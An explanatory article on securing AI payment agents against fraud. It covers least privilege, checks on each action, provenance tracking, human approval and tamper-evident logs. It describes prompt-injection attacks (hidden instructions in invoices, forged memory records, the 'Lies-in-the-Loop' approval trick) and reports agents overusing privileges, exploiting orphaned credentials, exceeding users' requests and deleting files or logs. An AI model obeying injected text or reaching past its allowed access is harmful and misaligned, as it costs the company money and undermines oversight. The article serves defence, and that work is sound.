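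Yang and colleagues also tried telling the models to prefer minimal privileges and to retry before escalating. This helped, but less once tools began to fail. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce needless high-privilege use either. It made Qwen2.5-7B much more likely to refuse harmful tasks, but the model's rate of needless high-privilege use rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Training aimed directly at privilege use worked better and cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 per cent.

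These results support Nannini and colleagues' argument, even though the test involved no attacker. Instructions and training change how often a model picks the powerful tool, but no model can pick it if the company removes it.

*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of over-privilege in ordinary use, identifies two habits behind it. A model asked to change several items tends to pick a tool that covers all of them instead of using a narrow tool several times. It also tends to switch to a stronger tool when the narrow one lacks some optional feature.

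Both benchmarks measure what models do with excess access. Neither measures how many companies grant it.

### From £2 million to £20,000 a day

Suppose the company's bank account holds £2 million. If the AI system's key lets it pay any amount to anyone, one bad payment order can send the full balance to a stranger.

With the limits in the grant above, the largest possible loss is

*L* = min(*B*, *a* × *n* × *d*)

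where *B* is the balance, *a* the maximum payment, *n* the number of payments allowed per day and *d* the number of days before somebody notices and stops the system. Four payments of £5,000 come to £20,000 a day.

| Limits on the key | Largest loss in one day | Largest loss in five days |
|---|---|---|
| None | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 |
| £5,000 per payment | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 |
| £5,000 per payment, four payments a day | £20,000 | £100,000 |
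| The same, registered payees only | £20,000, all to registered payees | £100,000, all to registered payees |

A cap on each payment achieves little by itself, because software can empty a £2 million account in minutes with 400 payments of £5,000. If there is also a daily limit of £20,000, the same loss takes 100 days. Noticing the problem in half the time then reduces the loss as much as halving the daily limit.

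Restricting an AI system's payments to registered payees limits who can receive the money, though not the maximum amount the system can pay out. A fraudster who supplies a new account number gets nothing, provided that the system can't register the account itself. Money sent to the wrong supplier is also much easier to recover than money sent to a criminal.

If the company has 300 suppliers and each sends one invoice a month, about 14 invoices arrive every working day. Under these limits, the system may pay only four of them, and staff have to handle the rest. Raising the limit to 14 payments would raise the largest possible daily loss to £70,000. A cap on the daily total could work better. If the average invoice is £900, 14 invoices come to £12,600, so a daily cap of £15,000 would usually let the system pay all of them while keeping the possible daily loss below £20,000.

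### What the limits still allow

The narrow key allows a good deal of harm:

- The system pays for the chairs twice.
- A dishonest supplier bills for goods it never sent, or splits an £18,000 invoice into four of £4,500 so that no person reviews it.
- The fraudster persuades a clerk to register the new account, after which it is an approved payee like any other.
- Someone floods the mailbox with plausible small invoices that use up the day's four payments, and real suppliers go unpaid.

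The permissions allow each of these payments. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on agents that calls the general problem "authority escalation through permitted scopes" and finds that current defences don't prevent it. A permission covers a class of payments, so determining whether the company owes this particular £4,800 requires checking that payment individually.

### NIST's project on agent identity

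The duty to give an agent only the permissions its task needs depends on somebody knowing what those are. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security standards, asked the public how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent when "its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". The question appears in the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

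The paper proposes a project to apply existing identity standards, such as OAuth, to agents inside organisations. It would cover identifying agents, authorising them, delegating users' rights to them, logging what they do and tracking where their data came from. The first phase leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with example implementations.

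Galluzzo (2026), a co-author, reports in the description of his November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The August blog post drew on those comments, and Booth and colleagues followed it in October with a post on design principles. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and NCCoE invites feedback there on a rolling basis. The demonstration is still being planned.

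None of this is binding, though the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement standards and what regulators expect. The technical standards are also unsettled. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, identity specialist Flanagan (2026) reviews the competing proposals for agent authorisation and finds that two independent ones are both called AAuth. Companies don't have to wait for a standard to be settled, because they can already use short-lived tokens that have narrow permissions and are tied to one service.

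### Jobs that nobody can list in advance

The accounts-payable system has a narrow job, so the company can list the permissions it needs. But a general office assistant might book a hotel one day, edit a contract the next and pay an invoice the day after. The company could grant the assistant every permission it might need, which violates least privilege, or grant permissions as each task comes up.

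The second approach is better, but a person or software must decide on each request. People who face constant requests start to click "allow" without reading them. If software grants every request, an email that influences the model can also influence its permissions.

Even an agent given narrow permissions may gain access beyond them. NIST warns that an agent looking for ways to reach its goal may exploit vulnerabilities or find orphaned credentials, which are working keys that nobody manages any more.

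### Harmless permissions that combine

A company can review each permission separately, find nothing wrong and still have a dangerous system, because some permissions are dangerous only in combination. A system that can both edit bank details and pay suppliers could send money to the wrong account, and one that can both read contracts and send email could leak the contracts.

The number of permission combinations grows quickly. Ten permissions form 45 pairs and thirty form 435, not counting larger groups. Splitting the permissions among several agents doesn't necessarily help. If one agent maintains supplier records and another makes payments, a fraudster needs to mislead only the first, because the second will pay the altered account.

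*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) analyses how permissions spread across a company's agents might combine. This analysis takes place at the design stage and can identify arrangements that need redesign, an approval step or a check while the system runs. Combining data raises the same difficulty. In its concept paper, NIST asks how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has assembled from several sources, and whether the user may see the result. There is no established answer yet. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 primary sources, name runtime enforcement and limits on combined permissions as the two main unresolved gaps.

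### Broad access for convenience

Operators often knowingly grant an agent more access than its task needs, because a long-lived key with wide access is frequently the fastest way to get it working. NIST describes early deployments as prioritizing features and immediate value over security. For consumer agents, NIST reports broad agreement that the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", or people will keep sharing their passwords.

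ETSI's wording ties permissions to what the system's functionality requires, but the company decides what that functionality is, so it can justify broader permissions with a broader description. A tool for editing bank details looks necessary if the company describes its product as "managing supplier payments", but plainly excessive if it describes the product as "paying approved invoices to registered suppliers".

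An auditor could test the company's choice by comparing the permissions on the AI system's key with those the system has used over the past three months, and asking the company to justify keeping each unused permission. Some will be justified, such as permission for a refund operation that the company needs once a year. The company can grant that permission on the day it is needed and remove it afterwards.

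## Checking each action before it is carried out

When a model writes a tool call to pay £4,800 for chairs into account 12345678, a person or a program has to check that the company owes the money and that the account belongs to the firm that delivered the chairs. This has to happen before the bank receives the call, because checking permissions doesn't establish either fact.

The weakest checks use only the tool call. Stronger ones also use the company's records, the agent's earlier steps or the origin of each value. The fraudster's email is a good test for all of them. Suppose the company still lets the agent edit supplier records, so the agent's permissions don't stop the attack, and the email contains hidden instructions to change the supplier's account and then pay the invoice.

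### Format and values

*Output validation* means checking a model's output against fixed rules before passing it on. For `create_payment`, the harness can require a positive amount with two decimal places, a six-digit sort code, and a payee and invoice that both exist in the company's records. If a field is missing, the harness should reject the call rather than guess the value.

When the harness passes the output to a program that interprets commands, it also has to keep that program from treating the output as a command. A database, for example, can accept a name such as O'Neill Chairs as a parameter, separate from the command, and will then never interpret the name as part of the command, whatever characters it contains.

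A value can look acceptable and still refer to the wrong thing. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested agents that were allowed to delete files only inside one folder, which contained a link to a protected folder elsewhere. The agents tried 34 times to delete files through the link. A check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34 attempts, because each path began with the permitted folder's name. A check that first followed the link blocked them all. Similarly, a rule against paying the same invoice number twice fails if the software treats "INV-3317" and "INV 3317" as different numbers.

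Both of the fraudster's calls pass validation. The new account number has the right number of digits because the account is real, and it matches the supplier's record because the first call changed it.

### Structured calls only

The harness also needs a rule for what counts as a call, because models often mention actions without requesting them. A model that spots the fraud might write, "The email asks me to run create_payment for £4,800 to a new account, and I won't do that." A harness that searched the text for an operation and an amount would mistake this refusal for a call and pay the fraudster.

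In one of Leong's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 never produced a structured call to delete the files, but 43 to 55 per cent of its responses mentioned the deletion tool while talking about taking action. Whether that is dangerous depends on how the harness parses the text. Leong recommends that the harness run only structured tool calls.

The rule is very easy to follow where the model's output has a separate field for tool calls. Software for running open-weight models locally doesn't always fill that field, so the harness may have to look for a structured pattern in the text. An email quoted in the model's answer could contain such a pattern.

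The rule prevents accidents, but it doesn't stop the fraudster, whose instructions lead the model to write two proper calls.

### A decision on the exact parameters

The joint guidance from the six cyber security agencies recommends that software decide on each action, but says little about what the decision should depend on. Wu and colleagues fill in much of that detail. They use *execution boundary* for the last point at which software can still refuse an action before it has an outside effect. At that point, an action gets an "allow" only if all of these conditions hold:

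- The action is complete, with one fixed value for every amount, recipient and other detail that matters.
- It stays within a structured record of what the user asked for.
- The root policy, a set of rules that day-to-day operators can't override, permits it.
- The operational policy, which can add restrictions but not remove any, permits it too.
- Every piece of evidence that either policy requires is valid.

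Evidence can be valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only "valid" counts. If the database of purchase orders is down, the payment waits. Because the operational policy can only add restrictions, the actions allowed under both policies are always a subset of those the root policy would allow alone:

Allowed(root, operational) ⊆ Allowed(root)

After an "allow" decision, the software issues a single-use grant for that exact action before any money is released. When the harness presents the grant, the software rechecks the action, policies, evidence and time. It must then mark the grant as used and make the payment in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both pass the check before either had used up the grant.

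Wu and colleagues' example is a request to transfer up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency, to an approved recipient called Alice. The agent proposes sending 7,500, and the software issues a grant for that payment. If anyone then changes the recipient to Bob, the grant no longer matches the action and the transfer fails. In their tests, 49 checks of the rules and the grant's life cycle gave the specified results. In each of 100 rounds, they tried to use one grant 32 times at once, and exactly one attempt succeeded.

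These tests cover one kind of transfer in a small demonstration program. Wu and colleagues say the scheme doesn't establish that the evidence is true, that the record of the user's request is correct, or that every payment passes through the check.

Whether the fraudster's attack succeeds therefore depends on what the company writes down. If the recorded request is to pay the invoices due this week, changing a supplier's bank details falls outside it, and the attack fails at the first call. If the request is the vaguer "handle supplier emails", the change may go through. The payment then passes any rule that compares the account with the supplier's record. The policy blocks it only if it also requires evidence that someone confirmed the account with the supplier, for example by phoning a number already on file.

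A fraudulent email without hidden instructions is easier to catch at this stage. The model copies the false account number into the payment but leaves the supplier's record alone, so comparing the two exposes the difference. If the model mistakes a reminder for a new invoice, the single-use grant doesn't prevent the company from paying for the chairs twice, because the second payment gets its own grant. Preventing this requires a rule that blocks a payment if someone has already paid against the purchase order.

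Zhu and Wang add a check on the model's stated reasons. The model has to fill in a form that gives the purpose of the action, the tool, the expected effect, the risk and any untrusted sources it relied on. Software compares the form with facts that the company's own server holds. For an amount, the rule is

amount in the tool call ≤ amount on the form ≤ amount the user authorised

The software allows the action, sends it for review or denies it. If the checks give different results, the software applies the strictest one. A persuasive form cannot give the agent more authority than it already had.

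Zhu and Wang compared four versions of the check on 96 invented cases in which the form contradicted the facts:

| What the software checks | Contradictory cases allowed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| That the model gave some reason | 60 |
| That the form has the right structure | 55 |
| That the form also matches the tool call | 35 |
| That it also matches the server's facts | 0 |

They wrote the cases and the rules that define the right answers, so the zero shows only that the software follows its rules. The second row is still a useful warning, because more than half of the contradictions got past a check on structure. In a further test based on AgentDojo's banking tasks, all four versions stopped all 12 attacks from going straight through, because payments counted as high-risk and went to review. The full version denied the attacks outright, so no reviewer could approve one by mistake.

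In the chair attack, the server has its own record that the model read an outside email. If the model leaves the email off the form, the software denies the payment. If the model declares the email, the payment goes to a person for review.

Some models have trouble producing the form. In July 2026, Zhu and Wang asked four models to produce it 224 times. They got no response 21 times and an unreadable response 43 times. Two models did everything right on their first attempts, while the small Nemotron 3 Nano led to the expected decision in only 7 of 24. A company using such a model would send many good payments to staff for review.

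### Rules over the whole sequence

A change to a supplier's bank details followed at once by a payment is suspicious, even though each step is routine. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that many violations are properties of a sequence, and that inspecting any single step won't reveal them. They define a policy as a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

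where *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is the path of steps it has taken so far, *s*\* is the action it proposes next and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The result is the probability that the action would break the policy. The function must be deterministic, so that an auditor who enters the same values gets the same result.

Ordinary access control is a special case of this check. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't, and it doesn't use the path, the parameters or the shared record. Instructions in a prompt don't count as a check because they don't enforce anything.

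The company could write a policy that returns 1 for any payment to a supplier whose bank details have changed in the past 30 days, unless someone has since confirmed the new account. This stops the fraudster's second call. A more patient fraudster might request only the change and wait for a genuine invoice the following week. The agent would handle that invoice in a new run, whose path doesn't include the change. The policy therefore works only if the shared record includes all changes to bank details, even those a clerk made by hand.

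With several policies, Kaptein and colleagues combine the results into one score:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If a policy on new accounts returns 0.5 and a policy on amounts just below the limit returns 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. This equals the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, which they wouldn't be for an invoice designed to avoid review. In practice, most useful policies return only 0 or 1, and a single violation then makes the score 1.

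The organisation then has to choose what to do at each score. Kaptein and colleagues frame this as getting as much useful work as possible from the agents while keeping expected violations below a fixed limit. The limit alone isn't enough, because software that blocked every task would prevent all violations but also leave suppliers unpaid.

Running these rules should take little computation. The software doesn't need to reread all the earlier steps, because it can keep a short summary of them, such as whether a record has changed and whether a person has approved anything. But it has to run before each action, because software that reads the logs afterwards can only report a payment that has already been made.

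*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* contains no experiments and leaves open how to set meaningful probabilities. A harder problem is that somebody has to think of each bad sequence of actions in advance. The fraudulent email without hidden instructions leads to an ordinary sequence: the agent reads an email, looks up an order and makes a payment. The 30-day policy doesn't catch this, but the simpler comparison with the supplier's record does.

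### Tracking where the account number came from

Instead of listing bad sequences, the company can adopt a more general rule that text from outsiders may not decide who gets paid. To enforce it, software has to track where each value came from. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces this idea to 1970s computer security work on *information-flow control*.

The best-known version for AI agents is CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, gives a clear account of how it works. CaMeL uses two models, following a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison had proposed. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program, but never reads the emails. A second, quarantined model reads the emails and extracts facts from them, but can't call any tools. For the chair invoice,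 the planner's program might look like this:

```python
number  = ask_reader(email, "Which order is this invoice for?")
order   = find_order(number)
account = supplier_records[order.supplier].account
create_payment(account=account, amount=order.amount)
```

`ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. An interpreter runs the program line by line and labels each value with its sources. Before running `create_payment`, the interpreter passes the operation, the arguments and their labels to a policy function that returns "allow" or "deny".

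The quarantined model may well follow the hidden instructions, but it has no tools, and the program has no line that edits a supplier's record. The false account number doesn't reach the bank either, because the program takes the account from the company's records. If the planner had mistakenly taken it from the email, the label would have shown its source and the policy would have denied the payment. Separating the two models would not have stopped that payment by itself, because an attacker could still supply a false value for a correctly chosen call.

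In the second line of the program, the order number comes from the email and determines which supplier gets the money, so under strict tracking the account number also carries the email's label. A policy that denied every such payment would stop the company from paying anyone. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term *endorsement* for a rule that lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. The company could endorse an order number if it matches an open, unpaid order for delivered goods. A fraudster could then at most make the company pay a genuine debt to the right supplier.

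The same check also blocks a supplier that really has changed banks, so a person has to confirm the new account. The labels also have to be stored with the data. If an agent copies an account number from an email into the supplier records without its label, a program that later reads the records will treat the number as trusted.

The main drawback is that agents may finish fewer tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares defences on tasks from AgentDojo. Without any defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63 per cent of its tasks when nobody was attacking it, and a fixed set of attacks succeeded 50 per cent of the time. In most results for CaMeL and DRIFT, another defence, attacks succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. But completion rates without an attack ranged from 26 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the defence. A low attack success rate is also weaker evidence of security when a system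 fails at most of its ordinary work, since it may fail at the attacker's task for the same reasons.

Tasks fail partly because the planner has to write its program without seeing the data. Planning this way works for invoices, which all go through much the same steps, but it is much harder for an agent that operates a screen and can't know in advance what will appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for AgentDojo needed about five tool calls on average. It also reports that the number of branches in a plan rose from 3.7 to as many as 39.7 for computer use, because each possible screen needs its own fallback.

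Branches also give an attacker some influence over what the program does. Suppose the program pays immediately if an invoice is overdue and otherwise waits until Friday. The fraudster can't add a step, but can write "overdue" on the invoice to choose which step runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, calls this *branch steering*, and its design does not prevent it.

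*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL's tracking can miss a dependency when a branch doesn't run. For example, a program might set `hold_payment` to false and change it to true only if the email mentions a dispute. If the email doesn't mention one, the value stays false and keeps its trusted label, even though it depended on the email. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking catches every dependency, and its developers call such a proof a crucial direction for further work.

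Other successors try to make the approach less rigid. In a simple tracking system, an agent that reads one untrusted email may be unable to do anything sensitive for the rest of its run. *APPA* (2026) replaces the refusal with a list of ways to continue, such as completing a missing step first, getting authority for one call, or reading the email in an isolated subtask. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before it runs. The company could then combine the two approaches and require that someone confirm a changed account before any program pays it.

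### Better models as an alternative

All of this takes work to build, and some people would prefer to wait for models that don't fall for fraudulent emails. Leong's results offer some support for waiting. In the study, an agent has a tool that deletes all the files in a workspace. Its stored memory contains a genuine record with an instruction to keep the files and a forged record, presented as having high authority, with an instruction to delete them. Leong first published the study in August 2026 and corrected several of its headline results in October.

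GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all called the deletion tool in every one of 150 trials when given one forged record that named the folder. With 50 varied forgeries, the average failure rate across 29 models was 1.2 per cent if only calls that name the protected folder count as failures, 12.9 per cent if calls that delete a larger folder containing it also count, and 20.2 per cent if any deletion counts. The 12.9 per cent figure is the most sensible measure of the danger, since deleting the larger folder also destroys the protected one, but Leong chose that rule after seeing the data.

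In a separate test with prewritten conversations, Leong compared 37 models from three developers. In half of the conditions, a notice replaced any content without a valid digital signature before the model read it.

| Developer | Models | Attacks that succeeded | With unsigned content removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 65.1% | 4.8% |
| Google | 10 | 43.7% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 8 | 0% | 0% |

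Attack success rates differed widely between model generations, which the averages don't show. Attacks succeeded at most 2.5 per cent of the time against Google's three newest models in the test, but 80 to 100 per cent of the time against its 2.5 series. No attack succeeded in the 14,613 responses from the eight Anthropic models. This is the best evidence for relying on the model to resist attacks, although the full set of 41,455 responses came from only 44 distinct prompts.

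Leong cautions that the Anthropic result could mean either that the models recognised which instructions to follow or that they were reluctant to call tools whatever the content. The test included no matching set of legitimate requests to tell these apart. Elsewhere in the study, two Claude models deleted files in many trials after a casual request from a colleague, so general reluctance is probably not the whole explanation. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also deleted the files in 69 per cent of trials when the instruction was the third item on a mundane task list. The zero therefore doesn't hold for every attack on those models.

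A model's behaviour can also change without the company changing anything. Under the same test conditions, GPT-4.1 called the deletion tool in 1 of 126 trials on one version of the provider's servers and in 16 of 74 on another. Asking the model to check for forgeries first is also unreliable. GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in 6 of 150 trials with one such instruction, and in all 150 trials with a longer one that ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request.

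Leong then put checks outside the model and ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records before a model read them. In the other trials, it blocked all 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder. The checks are fixed rules that worked as designed, and Leong doesn't present the result as an estimate of how well they would withstand an attacker who adapts. They also didn't interfere much with legitimate work. The agents carried out 120 of 150 legitimate deletions, and 144 of 150 when Leong raised a limit on the length of their output.

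But when a validly signed record contained a request to delete files inside the permitted folder, the agents deleted them in 31 of 42 trials. The software checked the signature and the folder, but it had no rule for checking whether anyone wanted those files deleted. A company that checks only the payee list and the £5,000 limit could likewise let through a payment that nobody wanted.

Better models will probably make fewer bad tool calls, and that may be enough for minor actions such as sorting emails. It isn't enough for payments, because a fraudster's email can be entirely plausible, and no model can tell from the email alone whether a supplier has changed banks. The model has to check a source outside the email, and the company can enforce that check in software with little delay. In a small test on one computer, Zhu and Wang's full check took about a third of a millisecond or less in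 95 per cent of cases.

A better model may be more useful where the records are wrong. If a dishonest supplier sends thirty of the forty chairs ordered and a warehouse worker signs for forty, the order, delivery record and invoice all agree, and every check in the software passes. A model that detected that the supplier's deliveries had been getting lighter could at least flag the delivery for a manual count.

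## Human approval, records and stopping an action

Some bad actions, such as the payment for ten chairs that never arrived, will get through any set of checks. A company therefore also needs a person to approve the riskiest actions, a record of what happened, and a way to stop the system and undo what it has done.

### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse them, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Like Article 15, Article 14 will apply to the vendor's hiring agent from December 2027 but not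 to the accounts-payable system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action before it happens. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt from this rule. For everything else, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A provider could meet that standard by having a recruiter read rejection emails after an AI agent has sent them.

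ETSI recommends that systems include capabilities for human oversight (provision 5.1.4-1) and produce outputs that people can easily assess (5.1.4-2). It sets a requirement ("shall") only where oversight is a risk control, in which case Developers or System Operators must "design, develop, verify and maintain" technical measures for it (5.1.4-3).

The word "verify" could matter because a company that lists human approval among its controls needs some evidence that the approval works. Approval would be hard to defend if staff click the button without reading what they are approving. The company could test this by adding a few fake payments that should be rejected to the queue each month and counting how many the approvers reject.

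### What the approver has to see

Suppose the harness holds the chair payment and shows a clerk this question: "Pay Supplier 2093 £4,800 for invoice INV-3317?" Every word is accurate, and a careful clerk would still click "approve", because the question leaves out the account number and the fact that it changed this morning. A more useful request would look like this:

```text
PAY     £4,800.00 to account 12345678, sort code 00-00-00
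FOR     INV-3317, 40 chairs, order PO-1186, delivery signed for
SOURCE  Account number from supplier record, changed today at 10:42
        Change requested in an email from outside the company
        Nobody has confirmed the new account with the supplier
EFFECT  Money normally arrives within seconds
        The company cannot cancel the payment once sent
```

The first line gives the exact action, with the values the bank will receive. The source lines show the clerk that a stranger's email determined where the money goes. The effect lines show why a ten-minute phone call to the supplier is worthwhile.

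The harness should build the text of the approval request from the tool call and the company's own records. If the model writes the summary, an attacker who hijacks the model can control what the approver reads. The layout can also mislead. In 2025 the security company Checkmarx described an attack on Claude Code that it called "Lies-in-the-Loop", in which planted text made the request for permission so long that the dangerous command scrolled out of view.

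An approval should cover only the values shown on the screen. A single-use grant like the one Wu and colleagues describe can enforce this. If the clerk is away, the system should hold the payment until the clerk can review it.

### Why approving everything fails

Asking a person to approve every action can leave too little time to check each one, so it may not be the safest policy. At 14 invoices a day and eight tool calls per invoice, including searches and look-ups, a clerk gets 112 requests a day. If the clerk spends an hour on them, each gets about 32 seconds, which isn't enough to phone anyone to verify a request.

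The rarity of bad actions makes this worse. Over 250 working days, the clerk would answer 28,000 requests. If four are fraudulent, there are about 7,000 harmless requests for each fraudulent one, and few people would still read closely after approving that many.

Anthropic (2026) reports in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its programming agent approve 93 per cent of the permission requests they see. The company considers approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, a reason to ask less often.

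The 93 per cent approval rate doesn't by itself measure fatigue. If 93 per cent of the requests were fine, the users may have judged every request correctly. To measure their accuracy, somebody has to know which requests were bad, and the approval rate doesn't show that.

Another Anthropic study from 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when needed. That can work for a programmer who has the agent's output on screen, but it works much less well for a payment system that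 runs while the finance team does other things, and a sent payment is harder to reverse than a code change.

Software can take over some of the reviewing. Claude Code's auto mode uses another model to block actions that look unsafe or that the user never asked for. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The sample is small, and Anthropic was testing its own product. A miss rate of about one in six is tolerable for file edits that a bored human would otherwise review, but far too high for sending £4,800 to a new account.

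### Approval for high-impact actions

The usual approach is to seek a person's approval only for high-impact actions, as the six cyber security agencies recommend in their joint guidance. These actions may be a small share of what agents do. In Anthropic's study, only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls made through its public interface appeared irreversible, although a model classified them.

If three of the accounts-payable system's daily requests go to the clerk instead of 112, the same hour allows 20 minutes for each. The company then has to choose the right three. Its £5,000 limit is a poor guide on its own, since the fraudulent chair payment comes to £4,800 and anyone who learns the limit can stay under it. A better set of triggers might be:

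- any change to a supplier's bank details
- the first payment to a new or recently changed account, whatever the amount
- a payment that takes the week's total for one supplier above £5,000
- anything that sends contracts or personal data outside the company.

The first two triggers each catch the fraudster. The third catches the supplier who splits a large invoice, but it will also stop some honest suppliers who send two invoices in a week. Software should apply the triggers, because an agent that controls when to request approval can be manipulated into not requesting it.

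None of this catches the ten missing chairs, because the clerk relies on the same signed delivery note that the software used and has no extra reason to doubt it. People can also be fooled, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Companies have long required two people to sign for very large payments, which makes it harder to get one approved by deceiving or bribing someone.

Some actions can't wait for human approval. A bank's fraud model, for example, has to freeze a card within seconds to be useful. A person gets involved afterwards, so the customer needs a phone line to someone who can unfreeze the card quickly.

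### What a log entry has to hold

Three days after the payment, the real chair supplier calls to ask where its money is. Someone at the company has to work out what happened, but the bank statement doesn't show why £4,800 left the account.

A usable log entry for the payment might look like this (again with invented field names):

```json
{
  "entry": 88214,
  "time": "2026-12-07T10:42:16Z",
  "agent": "accounts-payable-01",
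  "versions": {"model": "4.1", "instructions": "31"},
  "inputs": [
    {"type": "email", "id": "msg-55120",
     "origin": "outside", "sha256": "9f2c..."},
    {"type": "purchase_order", "id": "PO-1186"},
    {"type": "supplier_record", "id": "2093",
     "last_changed_by": "entry 88213"}
  ],
  "output": {
    "id": "call_017",
    "name": "create_payment",
    "payee": "Supplier 2093",
    "sort_code": "00-00-00",
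    "account_number": "12345678",
    "amount": 4800.00,
    "currency": "GBP",
    "reference": "INV-3317"
  },
  "credential": "bank-key-07",
  "decision": {
    "result": "allow",
    "rule": "below 5000 GBP",
    "policy_version": "12",
    "human_approver": null
  },
  "result": {"status": "paid", "bank_reference": "730114"},
  "previous_entry_hash": "41d8..."
}
```

`inputs` lists what the model had read, and `output` is the complete tool call, copied exactly. `credential` identifies the key but does not contain it, so that anyone who steals the log does not also get working keys. `decision` gives the rule that let the payment through and shows that no person approved it. `result` comes from the bank.

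With this entry, the investigation takes a few minutes. Entry 88213, logged seconds earlier, shows the last change to the supplier's record and lists the same email, msg-55120, which came from outside. The investigator can search the rest of the log for that email's identifier to find anything else it influenced. The `sha256` value is a fingerprint of the email's contents, so the investigator can confirm that the stored copy is the one the model read.

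It is best to write the entry in two steps, saving everything except the result before the harness contacts the bank and adding the result afterwards. If the harness crashes between the two steps, the entry will have no result, so somebody will know to ask the bank whether the payment went through. If the software writes entries only after success, a crash after the payment but before the entry is written leaves no record of the payment.

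The log can also include the model's explanation, but only as another output. An entry such as "routine update requested by supplier" shows an investigator only what the model wrote, and the model may have written it because an email suggested it.

### Logging in the ETSI standard and Article 12

ETSI requires logging for security compliance, incident investigations and fixing vulnerabilities, but doesn't specify which fields a log must contain. A log containing only "10:42 payment made" would record a system action but be of little help to an investigator.

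Provision 5.1.2-3 separately requires developers to create an audit trail covering the operation and management of the system's models, datasets and prompts. ETSI also recommends that they log changes to system prompts and other configuration. These records make the `versions` field useful, because an investigator needs the system prompt that was in force when a payment went out, and the vendor may have changed it since.

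Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The Act generally requires providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

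Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For the vendor's hiring agent, the provider has to decide which events are relevant. It could reasonably follow the biometric list, which already covers the input, the reference data and the human decision. The list omits the action that followed, because its drafters had in mind a system that reports a match to an officer.

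### Keeping the log out of the system's reach

A log is poor evidence if the system it describes can edit it. The fraudster's email could instruct the model to delete log entries 88213 and 88214 after making the payment. An agent with a tool for deleting old files might also delete the logs without any malicious instruction, to free space on a full disk.

According to the security blog jcmunera, joint-agency guidance on agents recommends isolating agents so they cannot write to logs, and quarantining any request to delete log entries. A quarantined request is held until a person reviews it. The request also serves as a warning, because an accounts-payable system, for example, has no ordinary reason to delete log entries.

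The model shouldn't have a logging tool that can change past entries, and ideally it shouldn't write the log at all. The harness, or a small separate program between the harness and the bank, records each call as it passes. That program has a key that can add entries but not alter or remove them.

The last field in the sample entry helps to expose tampering by anyone else. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes. Each entry *e*ᵢ includes the fingerprint of the one before it:

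*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 88213, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 88214. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every later fingerprint. A person with full control of the log can do that, so the company should send the latest fingerprint every hour or so to somewhere that person can't reach. The bank's payment records are another useful copy, because neither the agent nor the company's staff can edit them.

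Logs also create risks because they hold suppliers' personal data and the fraudster's text. If the company has a second AI model check the logs for signs of trouble, that model will read the fraudster's hidden instructions too.

### Stopping the system

If the clerk suspects fraud and switches off the accounts-payable system, the model can't write new tool calls, but payments it ordered earlier may still go out. The bank may have five payments scheduled for Friday, and the harness may be retrying a sixth that failed with a connection error.

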